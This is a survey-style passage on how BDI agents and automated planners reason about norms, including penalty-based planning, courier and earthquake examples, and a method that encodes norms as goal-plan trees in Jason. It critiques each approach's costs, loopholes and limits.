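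An agent could also combine a forecast with a check during execution. In *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, Ferrando and Cardoso enclose certain plans in safety shields, which detect and avoid violations as the plans run. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, they extend the shields to respond to changes made by other agents. A shield could catch a violation that the forecast missed. However, if it reacts only when the violation is imminent, the agent may already have taken an action that makes the violation unavoidable.

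## Generating norm-compliant plans with a planner

An agent that works from a library of ready-made plans can comply with its norms only if one of those plans has a lawful instance. If every instance of the flood plan broke a norm, the agent would have to violate one or leave the residents where they were, even if another combination of its actions would evacuate them lawfully. A planner is a program that can search for such a combination. Given a starting state, a goal and a description of each available action, it looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Norms can enter this search as conditions that the sequence must meet, or as penalties to minimize.

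### Norms as conditions on a path

*Reasoning over Norm Compliance via Planning* (Panagiotidi, Vázquez-Salceda and Dignum, 2013) presents a planner that takes norms into account while it builds a plan. *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents* (Panagiotidi, 2014) develops the approach in two versions. In both versions, a norm has activation, expiration and maintenance conditions. The maintenance condition must stay true while the norm is in force. For example, the maintenance condition of a speed limit is that the driver is not exceeding the limit.

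In the first version, each norm also has a repair condition, such as having paid a fine, and a time limit for achieving it. A path through the states is acceptable if one of the following is true of every norm:

- The norm never comes into force.
- The norm comes into force, and its maintenance condition holds until it expires.
- The maintenance condition fails, but the agent achieves the repair condition in time.

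Panagiotidi writes these alternatives as a formula in linear temporal logic and gives it to TLPLAN, a planner that abandons a partial path as soon as the path makes the formula false. A requirement that something eventually happens cannot become false partway, because a later action might still satisfy it, so she added a final check to TLPLAN. When a path reaches the goal, the planner assumes that nothing happens after the plan ends and rejects the path if a norm is still active or a violation has not been repaired.

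Because of the final check, an agent subject to a permanent norm could never finish a plan. The drivers in Panagiotidi's example have to get off their motorbikes at the end so that the traffic norms expire.

### A courier who may break traffic law

The example concerns a courier with two pizzas to deliver in the Eixample district of Barcelona. Driving the wrong way down a one-way street brings a fine of 30, and so does speeding. Arriving late brings 10 penalty points. If the courier cares equally about time, points and fines, the planner tries to minimise this cost:

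cost = (1 + minutes/30) + (1 + points/10) + (1 + fines/60)

(The text of the thesis gives a divisor of 50 for the fines and a starting fine of 10 for the courier, but the published costs fit a divisor of 60 and a starting fine of 0.) Under this formula, a fine is as bad as 15 extra minutes and a late delivery is as bad as 30.

Suppose the courier must reach customer A within 9 minutes. The other customer, B, expects a pizza within 21 minutes in one scenario and within 17 in another. The table compares three plans, with costs calculated from the formula.

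| Plan | Total minutes | Cost if B's limit is 21 minutes | Cost if B's limit is 17 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B by a lawful route | 23 | 3.77 | 4.77 |
| A first, then B by a wrong-way street | 16.5 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| B first, then A by a lawful route | 18.5 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

The totals include three minutes for handing over the last pizza and half a minute for getting off the bike, so the first plan reaches B after 19.5 minutes. That is soon enough in the first scenario, and the planner chose it. In the second scenario, the planner chose the wrong-way street. The 6.5 minutes saved would not justify a fine by themselves, but in this scenario the shortcut also prevents a late delivery.

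These costs apply only if somebody notices every violation. Panagiotidi suggests that an agent with a 50% chance of being caught could count only half the fine. The wrong-way plan would then cost 3.80, still slightly more than the lawful plan in the first scenario. If the chance fell below about 43%, the courier would choose the wrong-way plan even with time to spare.

### Repair norms and a faster planner

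The first version was slow. Most runs needed a search limit of more than 100,000 states, and some needed a million. Runs took up to five minutes, and some never finished. Panagiotidi had to divide the formula into parts, run them separately and compare the results by hand. The first version also could not represent an agent that breaks a norm, returns to compliance and then breaks the same norm again.

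In the second version, a violation activates a separate repair norm, such as a duty to pay a fine. That norm can have its own repair norm, perhaps a duty to pay a larger fine. The last norm in the chain has a maintenance condition that is always true, so the agent cannot violate it and must fulfil it before the plan ends. Otherwise the agent could escape all the consequences by ignoring the last duty.

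Panagiotidi offers two rules for when a plan may end. The stricter rule requires every norm to have expired, while the other requires only that the agent has dealt with the repair norms. In her example, a library charges borrowers the value of any book they fail to return. A borrower who has paid has nothing more to do under the second rule, but must still return the book under the first.

This version expresses norms in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, so an existing planner called Metric-FF can handle them. In the same seven courier scenarios, Metric-FF found the same plans as TLPLAN, examining 40 to 664 states and taking 0.99 to 4.96 seconds. The text gives the time as a second or less, but only one of the seven runs was that fast. With the planner built into a 2APL agent, whole runs took 3 to 7 seconds. If the best plan is still too costly, the agent can drop a goal and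 plan again, but the designer has to decide how the agent chooses which goal to drop.

The planner did not always find the lowest-cost plan. In the last two scenarios, the courier is bound to be late. With a weight of 8 on time and 2 on fines, the planner chose to speed. When the weight on time rose to 13, it chose to speed and take a wrong-way street. By the formula, that plan costs 24.42, while the earlier plan would have cost 24.28. The planner should have switched only when the weight on time exceeded 15. Both planners returned the higher-cost plan, so the cause is unclear, but Metric-FF does not guarantee the lowest cost. It guides its search by an estimate of the remaining cost and can miss the best plan when that estimate is too high.

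The fines also have a loophole. In the printed definitions, paying a wrong-way fine records that the courier has paid, and no action cancels the record. One payment of 30 therefore covers every wrong-way street in the plan, so further violations add no fines. A separate record for each violation would fix this.

### Adding penalties to the search

Krzisch and Meneguzzi, in *Planning in a Normative System*, give each norm a penalty and let the user choose what kind of plan to look for. The planner can find a plan that breaks no norm, the plan with the lowest total of actions and penalties, or a plan that deliberately breaks a norm. An agent new to a society might use the third kind to discover the sanctions there.

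Their simpler type of norm requires or forbids an action in a certain context. One example obliges an agent in England to drive on the left, with a penalty of 20. The formal definition is stricter than this example suggests, because an agent violates the obligation in any state where it is in England and does something else, such as parking the car. A ban on driving on the right would avoid the problem. The other type of norm applies to the plan as a whole and uses patterns such as "always", "at most once" and "within t steps".

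For the first type, Krzisch and Meneguzzi adapted Graphplan, a planner that works out which facts and actions are possible at each step and then searches backward from the goal. A naive version finds complete plans and then discards those that violate norms, while a better version abandons a partial plan at its first violation. This is easy when the planner can detect the violation from a single state, but norms about the whole plan are difficult to track when the search runs backward.

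They therefore used a forward search for the second type, which always extends the lowest-cost partial plan. The search distinguishes permanent violations from those a later action might repair. For example, a violation is permanent if a fact may be true at most once and has been true twice, but an agent that must visit a checkpoint at some time and has not yet done so might still comply. A search for lawful plans discards partial plans with permanent violations and keeps those whose violations might still be repaired.

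When the search minimises cost, it adds the penalty for a final violation immediately but adds the penalty for an unfinished duty only when the plan reaches the goal. Suppose every action costs 1 and missing the checkpoint adds a penalty of 5. If a plan reaches the goal in three actions without passing the checkpoint, the planner raises its cost from 3 to 8 and returns it to the queue. If another plan passes the checkpoint and reaches the goal in six actions, the planner chooses that one. If the plan through the checkpoint takes nine actions instead, the planner chooses the three-action plan and the agent accepts the penalty.

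Krzisch and Meneguzzi state that this guarantees the lowest cost. The guarantee depends on how the search recognises states it has already explored, which it skips, and the printed algorithm doesn't specify this. Two paths can lead to the same place, one through the checkpoint and one around it. If the program treats both arrivals as the same state, it may keep the shorter path and lose the lawful one. An implementation therefore has to include the record of norms when it compares states.

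They tested the planners on increasingly difficult problems in two settings. One was blocksworld, a standard test that involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In the other, agents travel between places, can get drunk in bars and sleep to sober up, and a norm forbids driving while drunk. With norms of the first type, the better Graphplan version was the only planner still finding lawful plans in blocksworld after about the 50th problem. The others ran out of time or memory. In the drink-driving problems, the forward search was faster than both versions of Graphplan.

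When norms applied to the whole plan, the naive Graphplan version solved only the small blocksworld problems. On large problems, a forward search that stored the status of each norm was somewhat faster than one that recomputed it each time. Memory measurements varied too much to show how much extra memory this storage used. The paper gives its results only as smoothed curves and does not time the planners without norms, so readers cannot tell how much the norms slowed planning.

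### Goals and norms in a single sum

Both of these approaches require the plan to achieve the agent's goals. Shams and colleagues let the planner choose among several goals, as long as it achieves at least one. Their actions take time and can overlap. A norm comes into force when the agent completes a certain action, and it requires or forbids another action before a deadline. The best plan π has the highest utility:

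utility(π) = value of the goals achieved − cost of the norms violated

In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. One norm forbids building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock, at a cost of 5. The other requires the agent to stop distributing water within 2 time units of detecting poison, at a cost of 10. The paper compares three plans:

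| Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | None | 25 |
| Hospital and camp | Shelter ban, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| Hospital and camp | None | 43 |

The second plan incurs two penalties for one shelter because the agent has detected a shock twice, and each detection activates a separate ban. The plan still scores higher than the fully lawful plan that runs only the hospital.

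Shams and colleagues use answer set programming, in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a general solver finds everything that fits. They prove that every answer is a valid plan, and that every valid plan within a maximum length has a corresponding answer. The designer currently has to find that maximum by trial. In the example, it is 13 time units, just enough to detect a shock (1), evacuate the area (5), secure it (3) and build the shelter (4). With a limit of 12, the solver would have found no plan for the camp, without indicating that a longer one existed.

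The program also differs from the printed model. In the model, the agent can evacuate only after detecting a shock and build a shelter only if it has not detected one. No action reverses a detection, so the camp is impossible. The program leaves out the condition on building, so it can find the two better plans.

A more general weakness is that the agent chooses whether to test the water. Testing adds no utility and can only create a duty to stop distributing the water, so an agent that maximises this utility has no reason to test. It could therefore supply a hospital with poisoned water without violating a norm. Activating the norm whenever poison is present, or requiring regular tests, would remove the incentive to avoid testing.

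Shams and colleagues present the program as a proof of concept and report no running times. At each of 13 time points the agent can start one of seven actions or none, which gives about 550 billion combinations before any conditions apply. A solver can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the example does not show how well this would work on a larger problem.

### Planners against libraries

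Krzisch and Meneguzzi argue that a plan library limits an agent to behaviour that somebody has written down. Panagiotidi calls ready-made plans rigid and sometimes unworkable, and she removed the rules for such plans from her 2APL agent. The argument is strongest when no plan in the library complies with the norms. The courier doesn't need a separate plan for every combination of addresses and deadlines, because the planner assembles a route from single moves.

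Panagiotidi also argues that methods that label actions or states as lawful or unlawful often reveal a problem only when the agent picks its next action. This criticism is fair for agents that check one step at a time, but it does not apply to ν-BDI or the agent of Hübner and colleagues, both of which look ahead even though they work from plan libraries.

Pardo and Straßer argue in *The Goal after Tomorrow* that agents should also look ahead when choosing goals. An agent that revises its goals while acting may already have carried out part of a plan whose violations were foreseeable. They therefore have the agent choose its goals during planning.

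The main objection to planners is how much computation the search takes, and Krzisch and Meneguzzi accept that planning from single actions takes more computation in practice. All these systems extend a basic form of planning in which deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. With a modest limit on the plan's length, the problem is NP-complete, as is finding the best set of plans in N-2APL. By comparison, the number of tests needed to annotate a plan library in the 2012 version of ν-BDI grows only in proportion to the numbers of plans, steps and norms.

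But reasoning about norms can be slow even with a plan library. The agent of Oren and colleagues needed about 13 seconds to choose values within a single given plan tree, longer than Metric-FF took to plan any of the courier's routes. The tasks and computers differed, so this does not show that planners are faster. None of the three planning projects tested a planner and a library on the same task.

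Krzisch and Meneguzzi write that Panagiotidi's use of PDDL is feasible only for small problems, because the combinations to check grow exponentially. A norm with k variables and n possible values for each has nᵏ combinations, so the growth is exponential in the number of variables but not in the size of the map. The wrong-way norm has three variables for streets, so 10 streets give 1,000 combinations and 100 streets give a million. This growth is still fast enough to support their concern about larger problems.

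They also write that her planners can return only compliant plans. Five of the seven courier plans contain violations, so this is true only if a repaired violation counts as compliance. Shams and colleagues write that her method can calculate utility only one step at a time, but in the thesis it minimises the cost of the whole plan. They also write that tests showed ν-BDI needs a reasonable amount of computation, although Meneguzzi and colleagues published no running times.

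In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents penalize violations of prohibitions when they plan, but ignore obligations until these come into force. They then fulfil the obligations in the order in which they arose. This makes planning simpler and faster, but the agent overlooks obligations that its own plan will create. For example, a courier who planned this way could accept an order without considering its deadline.

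The other objection is that a planner's choices are harder to predict, which is why Hübner and colleagues keep their agent within its library. The loopholes in the courier and earthquake examples support this objection. A planner considers every combination of actions, including those that satisfy the wording of a norm but defeat its purpose. The designer of a library can leave such combinations out without having thought of a norm against them.

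Even a lawful new plan may look unlawful to someone who sees only part of it. *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance* describes a method that searches for plans an observer would judge permissible after seeing only part of their execution. If the cleaning robot can reach the kitchen either by a corridor that also leads to the classified room or by another route, such a planner would prefer the other route, even though both are allowed. This makes the robot's compliance easier to recognise, but does not necessarily make its next move easier to predict.

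A hierarchical task network planner breaks a large task into smaller ones using methods that a programmer has written, so it can form new plans but only from known parts. Olson and colleagues use such a planner for the assistant that handles Karli's medical records. The assistant's norms only determine whether a proposed plan may run, so when Karli tells it that it must share her health conditions with her children, it treats this as permission and shares nothing until something else calls for the plan. In Panagiotidi's system, by contrast, an obligation can add steps that the agent's own goals do not require, such as paying a fine.

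## Writing compliance and violation into the plans themselves

A programmer can write the extra steps that norms require into an agent's plans beforehand, without using a planner. Winikoff and colleagues do this by turning each norm into a small goal-plan tree, with one branch for complying, one for knowingly breaking the norm and one for cases where the norm does not apply. The programmer links the tree to the agent's existing plans at the points where the norm matters. An unmodified BDI platform can run the result because the norm is represented as one more goal and the branches as plans for achieving it.

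One example is an agent that has to get to work. It can walk if the distance is short, use a ride-sharing service, drive if it has a car, or take public transport. In the public transport plan, the agent goes to the station, boards the train, waits until it arrives and gets off. Passengers must have a valid ticket or pay a fine, but the plan has no step for buying a ticket, so an agent unaware of the norm would break it on every trip.

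### The five parts of a norm

The method starts from a format called ADICO, which Crawford and Ostrom introduced in 1995 to describe the rules of institutions.

| Part | Meaning | In the ticket norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the norm applies to | A passenger on public transport |
| Deontic | "Must", "must not" or "may" | Must |
| Aim | The action or state concerned | Have a valid ticket |
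| Condition | When the norm applies | When riding public transport |
| Or else | What follows a violation | Pay a fine |

The method leaves out norms with "may" because they do not constrain anyone. The "or else" part of a norm is usually another norm, because a passenger could also refuse to pay the fine. This chain of norms ends with a penalty that somebody can impose by force.

### Turning a norm into a goal

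The deontic part determines what the agent does in each branch:

| Branch | "Must" norm | "Must not" norm |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | Do nothing and risk the penalty | Take the forbidden action and risk the penalty |
| Comply | Take the required action or achieve the required state | Do nothing |
| Norm does not apply | Do nothing | Take the action |

The agent can choose between violating and complying only if it fits the norm's attributes. Otherwise, only the last branch is available.

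In the printed tree, complying with the ticket norm means buying a ticket, but the norm's aim is for the passenger to have one. A passenger with a monthly pass already complies, yet an agent that followed the tree would still buy a ticket. A designer can avoid this by making the branch a subgoal of having a valid ticket, which an agent with a pass has already achieved.

The next step is to link the tree to the agent's plans. For a "must" norm, the link has to come at a point where the agent can still take the extra step. If the agent can buy tickets online at any time, the link can go at the start of the public transport plan. If only the station sells them, the link has to go between reaching the station and boarding.

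For a "must not" norm, the designer replaces every occurrence of the forbidden action in the agent's plans with the norm's goal. If a norm forbids phone calls on public transport, for example, the agent can then make a call only through a branch of that norm's tree.

### Labels instead of a single utility

The designer then labels each option with the consequences that matter to the agent's choice. Driving is fast and has a medium cost, while public transport is moderately fast and sustainable. Riding without a ticket brings an expected fine and a loss of reputation. Buying a ticket costs money but supports a public service. Winikoff and colleagues call these labels valuings, a term from Malle's work on how people explain their behaviour.

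To choose between options, the agent compares their labels using preference rules that the designer has written. An option is best if the agent prefers no other available option to it. The rules need not rank every pair, and if several options are best, the platform chooses among them in its usual way. The rules must not form a circle, because an agent that preferred driving to walking, walking to the train and the train to driving would have no best option.

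A norm's labels also count toward any plan that links to the norm, so the agent can consider the ticket or the fine while deciding whether to drive.

Winikoff and colleagues use labels because they think people rarely just compare the price of a ticket with the expected fine. People may also want to be good citizens, or worry about the embarrassment of getting caught. With separate labels, the designer doesn't have to put a monetary value on embarrassment.

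An earlier design did use numbers. In 2017, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, described a robot that chooses meals for an elderly person. Choosing pizza adds 20 points for the person's desires, for instance, and eating it subtracts 5 for health. A separate program finds the combination of plans with the best weighted sum. The weight of each value, such as health or wealth, changes over time:

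importance = salience × f(target − current level)

Salience is how much the value matters to the current goal, and the designer chooses the function f. If the person has eaten badly for a week, health falls further below its target and can count for more in the next choice. The 2026 example has no equivalent, so an agent that rode without a ticket yesterday is just as willing to do so today.

Labels also help an agent to explain itself. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of why an agent had fetched coffee from a particular place. The two most popular explanations both included a preference. One combined it with relevant facts, and the other made a specific comparison, for example that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. In two of the three groups, the lowest-ranked explanation was a bare statement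 that this was the best possible coffee. In a second survey, about a software assistant, people also favoured explanations with preferences. Neither survey tested whether labels lead to better decisions.

### How preferences change the journey

The agent in the example prefers faster options. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster, so public transport ranks equally with driving. Between equally fast options, it chooses the cheaper one.

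Ride-sharing costs 3, driving costs 2, the expected fine is 1.5 and a ticket costs 1. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that is below 1 if it values public spending and at least 1 if it does not. The table shows the published results for an agent that lives too far away to walk, with the adjusted costs added.

| Agent's situation | Cost with ticket | Cost without ticket | Choice |
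|---|---|---|---|
| Does not value sustainability, has a car | – | – | Drives |
| Does not value sustainability, has no car | – | – | Uses ride-sharing |
| Values sustainability, needs no ticket | – | 0 | Takes the train |
| Values sustainability, no car, factor of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Buys a ticket |
| Values sustainability, no car, factor of 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Rides without a ticket |
| Values sustainability, factor of 1, has a car that is unusually cheap to run | 1 | 1.5 | Drives |

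In the last case, driving has to cost less than 1. An agent unaware of the norm would still take the train, because the train would seem free. The norm therefore changes the agent's choice of plan, even though the agent neither buys a ticket nor breaks the rule.

With these costs, the agent buys a ticket whenever the factor is below 1.5. An agent with a factor of 1.2 gives no special credit to public spending but still buys one, because the fine would cost more.

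None of the rules uses the reputation label, so it has no effect on any of these choices. Embarrassment was one of the reasons for using labels, but it can't influence the agent unless the designer adds a rule for it.

Speed also takes absolute priority over cost. An agent that has a car and doesn't value sustainability will drive even if parking is very expensive and the train is free, so changing the fine or the fare cannot affect its decision. N-2APL's priorities have the same drawback. The method also allows a weighted sum of speed and cost, but the designer would then have to choose the weights.

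### Prohibitions on steps that a plan needs

An agent that complies with a "must not" norm skips the forbidden action and carries on with its plan. This works for a phone call on a train, because the rest of the journey doesn't depend on the call, but it can work badly when later steps need the skipped action.

In the flood plan, a designer would replace evacuate(X, Y) with a norm against moving people to unsafe areas. Suppose area 2 becomes unsafe after the agent has chosen it as the destination. If the agent complies, it skips the evacuation and sends emergency staff to area 1 while the residents are still there, even though the norm would have allowed it to move them to area 3. To make the agent reconsider, the designer would have to let the complying branch fail, so that the agent looks for another plan instance.

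The labels can also favour compliance too strongly. In a "must not" tree, complying has no label, while violating has labels for both the penalty and the action. If the labels for a phone call show only its price and the possible fine, an agent that prefers lower costs will never make the call, even in an emergency. The designer also has to add a label for the call's benefit.

The branch for agents outside the norm has no label either, on the grounds that it has no effect. That is true under a "must" norm, but under a "must not" norm this branch contains the action itself. For example, a conductor who is allowed to make calls on the train still has to pay for them, and without a label the agent would overlook that cost.

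### Running the method in Jason

Winikoff and colleagues implemented the full example in Jason. Each branch of a norm's tree becomes an ordinary Jason plan, and the programmer makes four additions:

1. **Links.** Each link takes one line of code.
2. **Labels.** The agent stores these as beliefs about its plans.
3. **Preferences.** These are rules for comparing two labels.
4. **A test for the best option.** The programmer records each plan's goal and context condition as beliefs, writes one rule that defines "best" and adds it to the context conditions of the plans concerned.

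The link uses a Jason feature that lets an agent react when it is about to pursue a goal. Before the agent goes to the station, it suspends its journey, deals with the ticket norm and then resumes. As printed, the line applies to any trip to the station, so an agent going there to meet a friend might buy a ticket too. The paper also gives a version for platforms without this feature, which avoids the problem by making the norm a step in the public transport plan.

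Because labels are beliefs, an agent could revise them during the journey. For example, an agent with a factor of 2 might leave home intending to ride without a ticket, then see inspectors at the station and raise its estimate of the fine from 1.5 to 5. If the link comes after the agent reaches the station, it will now buy a ticket.

Other platforms can make the choice among plans easier to program. In SARL, a context condition can be a number between 0 and 1, and the agent selects the plan with the highest number. JACK lets a programmer write a plan for choosing among other plans. The designer has to write the preferences by hand, but Winikoff and colleagues expect that a program could generate the rest of the code from the trees.

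### The evidence from the example

The evaluation first confirms that the agent can add a step to comply, violate a norm knowingly and change its plan because of a norm. It then makes four changes to the example to test how much code each one affects:

- **Exemptions.** Children under 5 travel free, as do people aged 65 and over outside peak hours. The programmer only has to redefine "passenger".
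- **Concession tickets.** Some passengers can buy a cheaper ticket if they carry a card. This needs a new norm with four branches, because a passenger can violate it by having no ticket or by having a cheap ticket without the card. The programmer also adjusts the link and the definition of "passenger".
- **Places to buy a ticket.** The programmer moves the link.
- **Working from home.** The agent may work from home up to three days a week and should attend certain meetings in person. It sets out for the office to comply, but the journey fails and it is now late. It prefers being on time to obeying the norm, so it joins the meeting from home.

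The last change works because the failed journey makes the agent late, and its preferences take lateness into account. A broken ticket machine would similarly have to change the agent's beliefs. Otherwise, buying a ticket would still count as the best option after the purchase failed, and the agent could not switch to riding without one.

These changes suggest that the method keeps norms fairly separate from the rest of a program. But its inventors made the changes to their own small example, and no other programmers tried the method. They leave it to future work to apply the method to a larger system and measure how much it slows an agent down.

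### The comparison with earlier systems

Winikoff and colleagues compare their method with seven earlier approaches. Besides systems discussed above, these include NBDI, an architecture in which agents consider norms when selecting goals; JaCaMo, a platform that notifies agents of new obligations; and work on social commitments, which are promises agents make to one another.

| Approach | Adds steps | Violates norms intentionally | Considers norms when selecting plans | Runs on an unmodified platform |
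|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative AgentSpeak(L) | No | No | Qualified | No |
| N-2APL | No | Yes | No | No |
| N-Jason | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NBDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ν-BDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| JaCaMo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Social commitments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The 2026 method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Agents in Normative AgentSpeak(L) respond to an obligation by adding a plan to their library. This does not count as adding steps to an existing plan, because the new plan runs separately from the journey. If its trigger is that the agent is riding the train, the agent starts to buy a ticket only after boarding. If the trigger comes earlier, the agent may buy a ticket and then drive to work. To comply without waste, the agent needs a purchase step inside the public transport plan, before boarding.

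N-2APL and N-Jason also turn an obligation into a separate goal. A deadline could make the agent buy its ticket earlier, but the boarding step would still not depend on the purchase.

Some of the other entries are open to dispute. The table lists NBDI as supporting intentional violation, but Yan and colleagues describe it as filtering out desires or actions that violate norms. The table also lists JaCaMo, although according to the paper it gives agents no means of reasoning about norms. A JaCaMo agent can break an obligation simply because its programmer wrote no plan to fulfil it, which is different from weighing the consequences and deciding to break it.

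The "no" for running Normative AgentSpeak(L) on an unmodified platform is also debatable. *Iovis*, the system's published code, includes a library and a source file that a developer adds to Jason. Its description also calls it an implementation of an AgentSpeak interpreter, so the answer depends on what counts as a modification.

The choice of columns favours the new method. If the table had a column for norms that arrive while the agent is running, the new method would get a "no" and N-Jason a "yes", since Lee, Padget and colleagues designed N-Jason to recognize previously unknown norms. A column for prohibitions on states would favour ν-BDI, which checks them by simulation. The table also omits planners such as Panagiotidi's, which can add steps to comply with a norm.

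### Replacing a banned state with a banned action

The method cannot directly handle a norm that forbids a state, such as being on a train without a ticket, because standard BDI platforms don't check in advance which states a plan will lead to. Winikoff and colleagues therefore suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state, in this case boarding without a ticket. They acknowledge that the two norms are not equivalent but say the replacement often works.

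A ban on boarding without a ticket fails if the ticket expires during the journey. Suppose an agent boards with 20 minutes left on its ticket for a 40-minute trip. It obeys the ban but spends the second half of the trip in the forbidden state, travelling without a valid ticket. An agent that simulated the journey could foresee this. The designer could also forbid boarding with a ticket that will expire before arrival, but would have to think of the case in advance.

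Complying with the replacement can also leave an agent stuck. If an agent without a ticket complies by skipping the boarding step, its next step is to wait until the train reaches its destination, so it would stay on the platform indefinitely unless the designer made the complying branch fail.

Replacing a norm about a state with a norm about an action can also fail because of what other agents do. Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties*, list a limit of four people in a lift as an example of a norm about a state. A designer might replace it with a ban on entering a lift that already holds four. If three people are inside and two robots enter at the same moment, both robots obey the ban, but the lift now holds five.

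Forbidding every action that leads to a forbidden state would be too strict. Kulicki and colleagues describe a person who has £10,000 in cash and an overdue debt of £20,000. Having an overdue debt is forbidden, so the rule would forbid paying back half, since the rest would still be overdue. It would also forbid a passenger whose ticket has expired from walking through the train to find the conductor, because the passenger would still have no valid ticket on arriving.

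They propose that an action should inherit a ban only if it leads from a lawful state to an unlawful one. This would forbid boarding without a ticket but allow the walk to the conductor. Under an optional further rule, an agent already in an unlawful state may not take an action that leaves it in violation if a lawful action would restore compliance at once. A passenger without a ticket would have to buy one by phone immediately if possible, but could otherwise still look for the conductor.

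Their rules apply to an action together with the states before and after it. In another of their examples, a builder works safely but may or may not finish before the deadline. Only finishing late is forbidden, so banning the action itself would also rule out finishing on time.

The replacement is necessary because of the platforms' limits. A formal language can express both kinds of norm, and d'Altan, Meyer and Wieringa show in *An integrated system for ought-to-be and ought-to-do constraints* that one system can do so without reducing either kind to the other. Winikoff and colleagues suggest handling bans on states by adding look-ahead to the agent or by attaching summaries of actions' effects to its plans. The BDI language CANPLAN can already look ahead through a plan before carrying it out, but an agent that relied on such a feature could no longer run on every standard platform.

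### The designer's work

The designer has to find every place in the agent's plans where a norm matters. If the agent also takes the train to visit clients and the designer forgets to link that plan to the ticket norm, the agent will travel without a ticket and without considering the fine. A program could find such places if the designer described the effects of every action, but Winikoff and colleagues doubt that the benefit would justify the work.

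The norm's condition can also cause errors, because the designer uses it to place the links but the standard branches check only the norm's attributes when the agent runs. With the age exemptions, the program defines a passenger as anyone who is at least 5 and either under 65 or travelling at peak time, whether or not they are on a train. If the designer used the same definition for the ban on phone calls, the ban would also apply to a 30-year-old's calls from home. To prevent this, the designer would have to add being on public transport to the branches' conditions.

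The agent also cannot adopt a new norm while running, because that would require adding plans to its program. Keeping each norm in its own tree makes norms easier to add and change, but a programmer still has to write the new tree and link it before the agent can take the norm into account.
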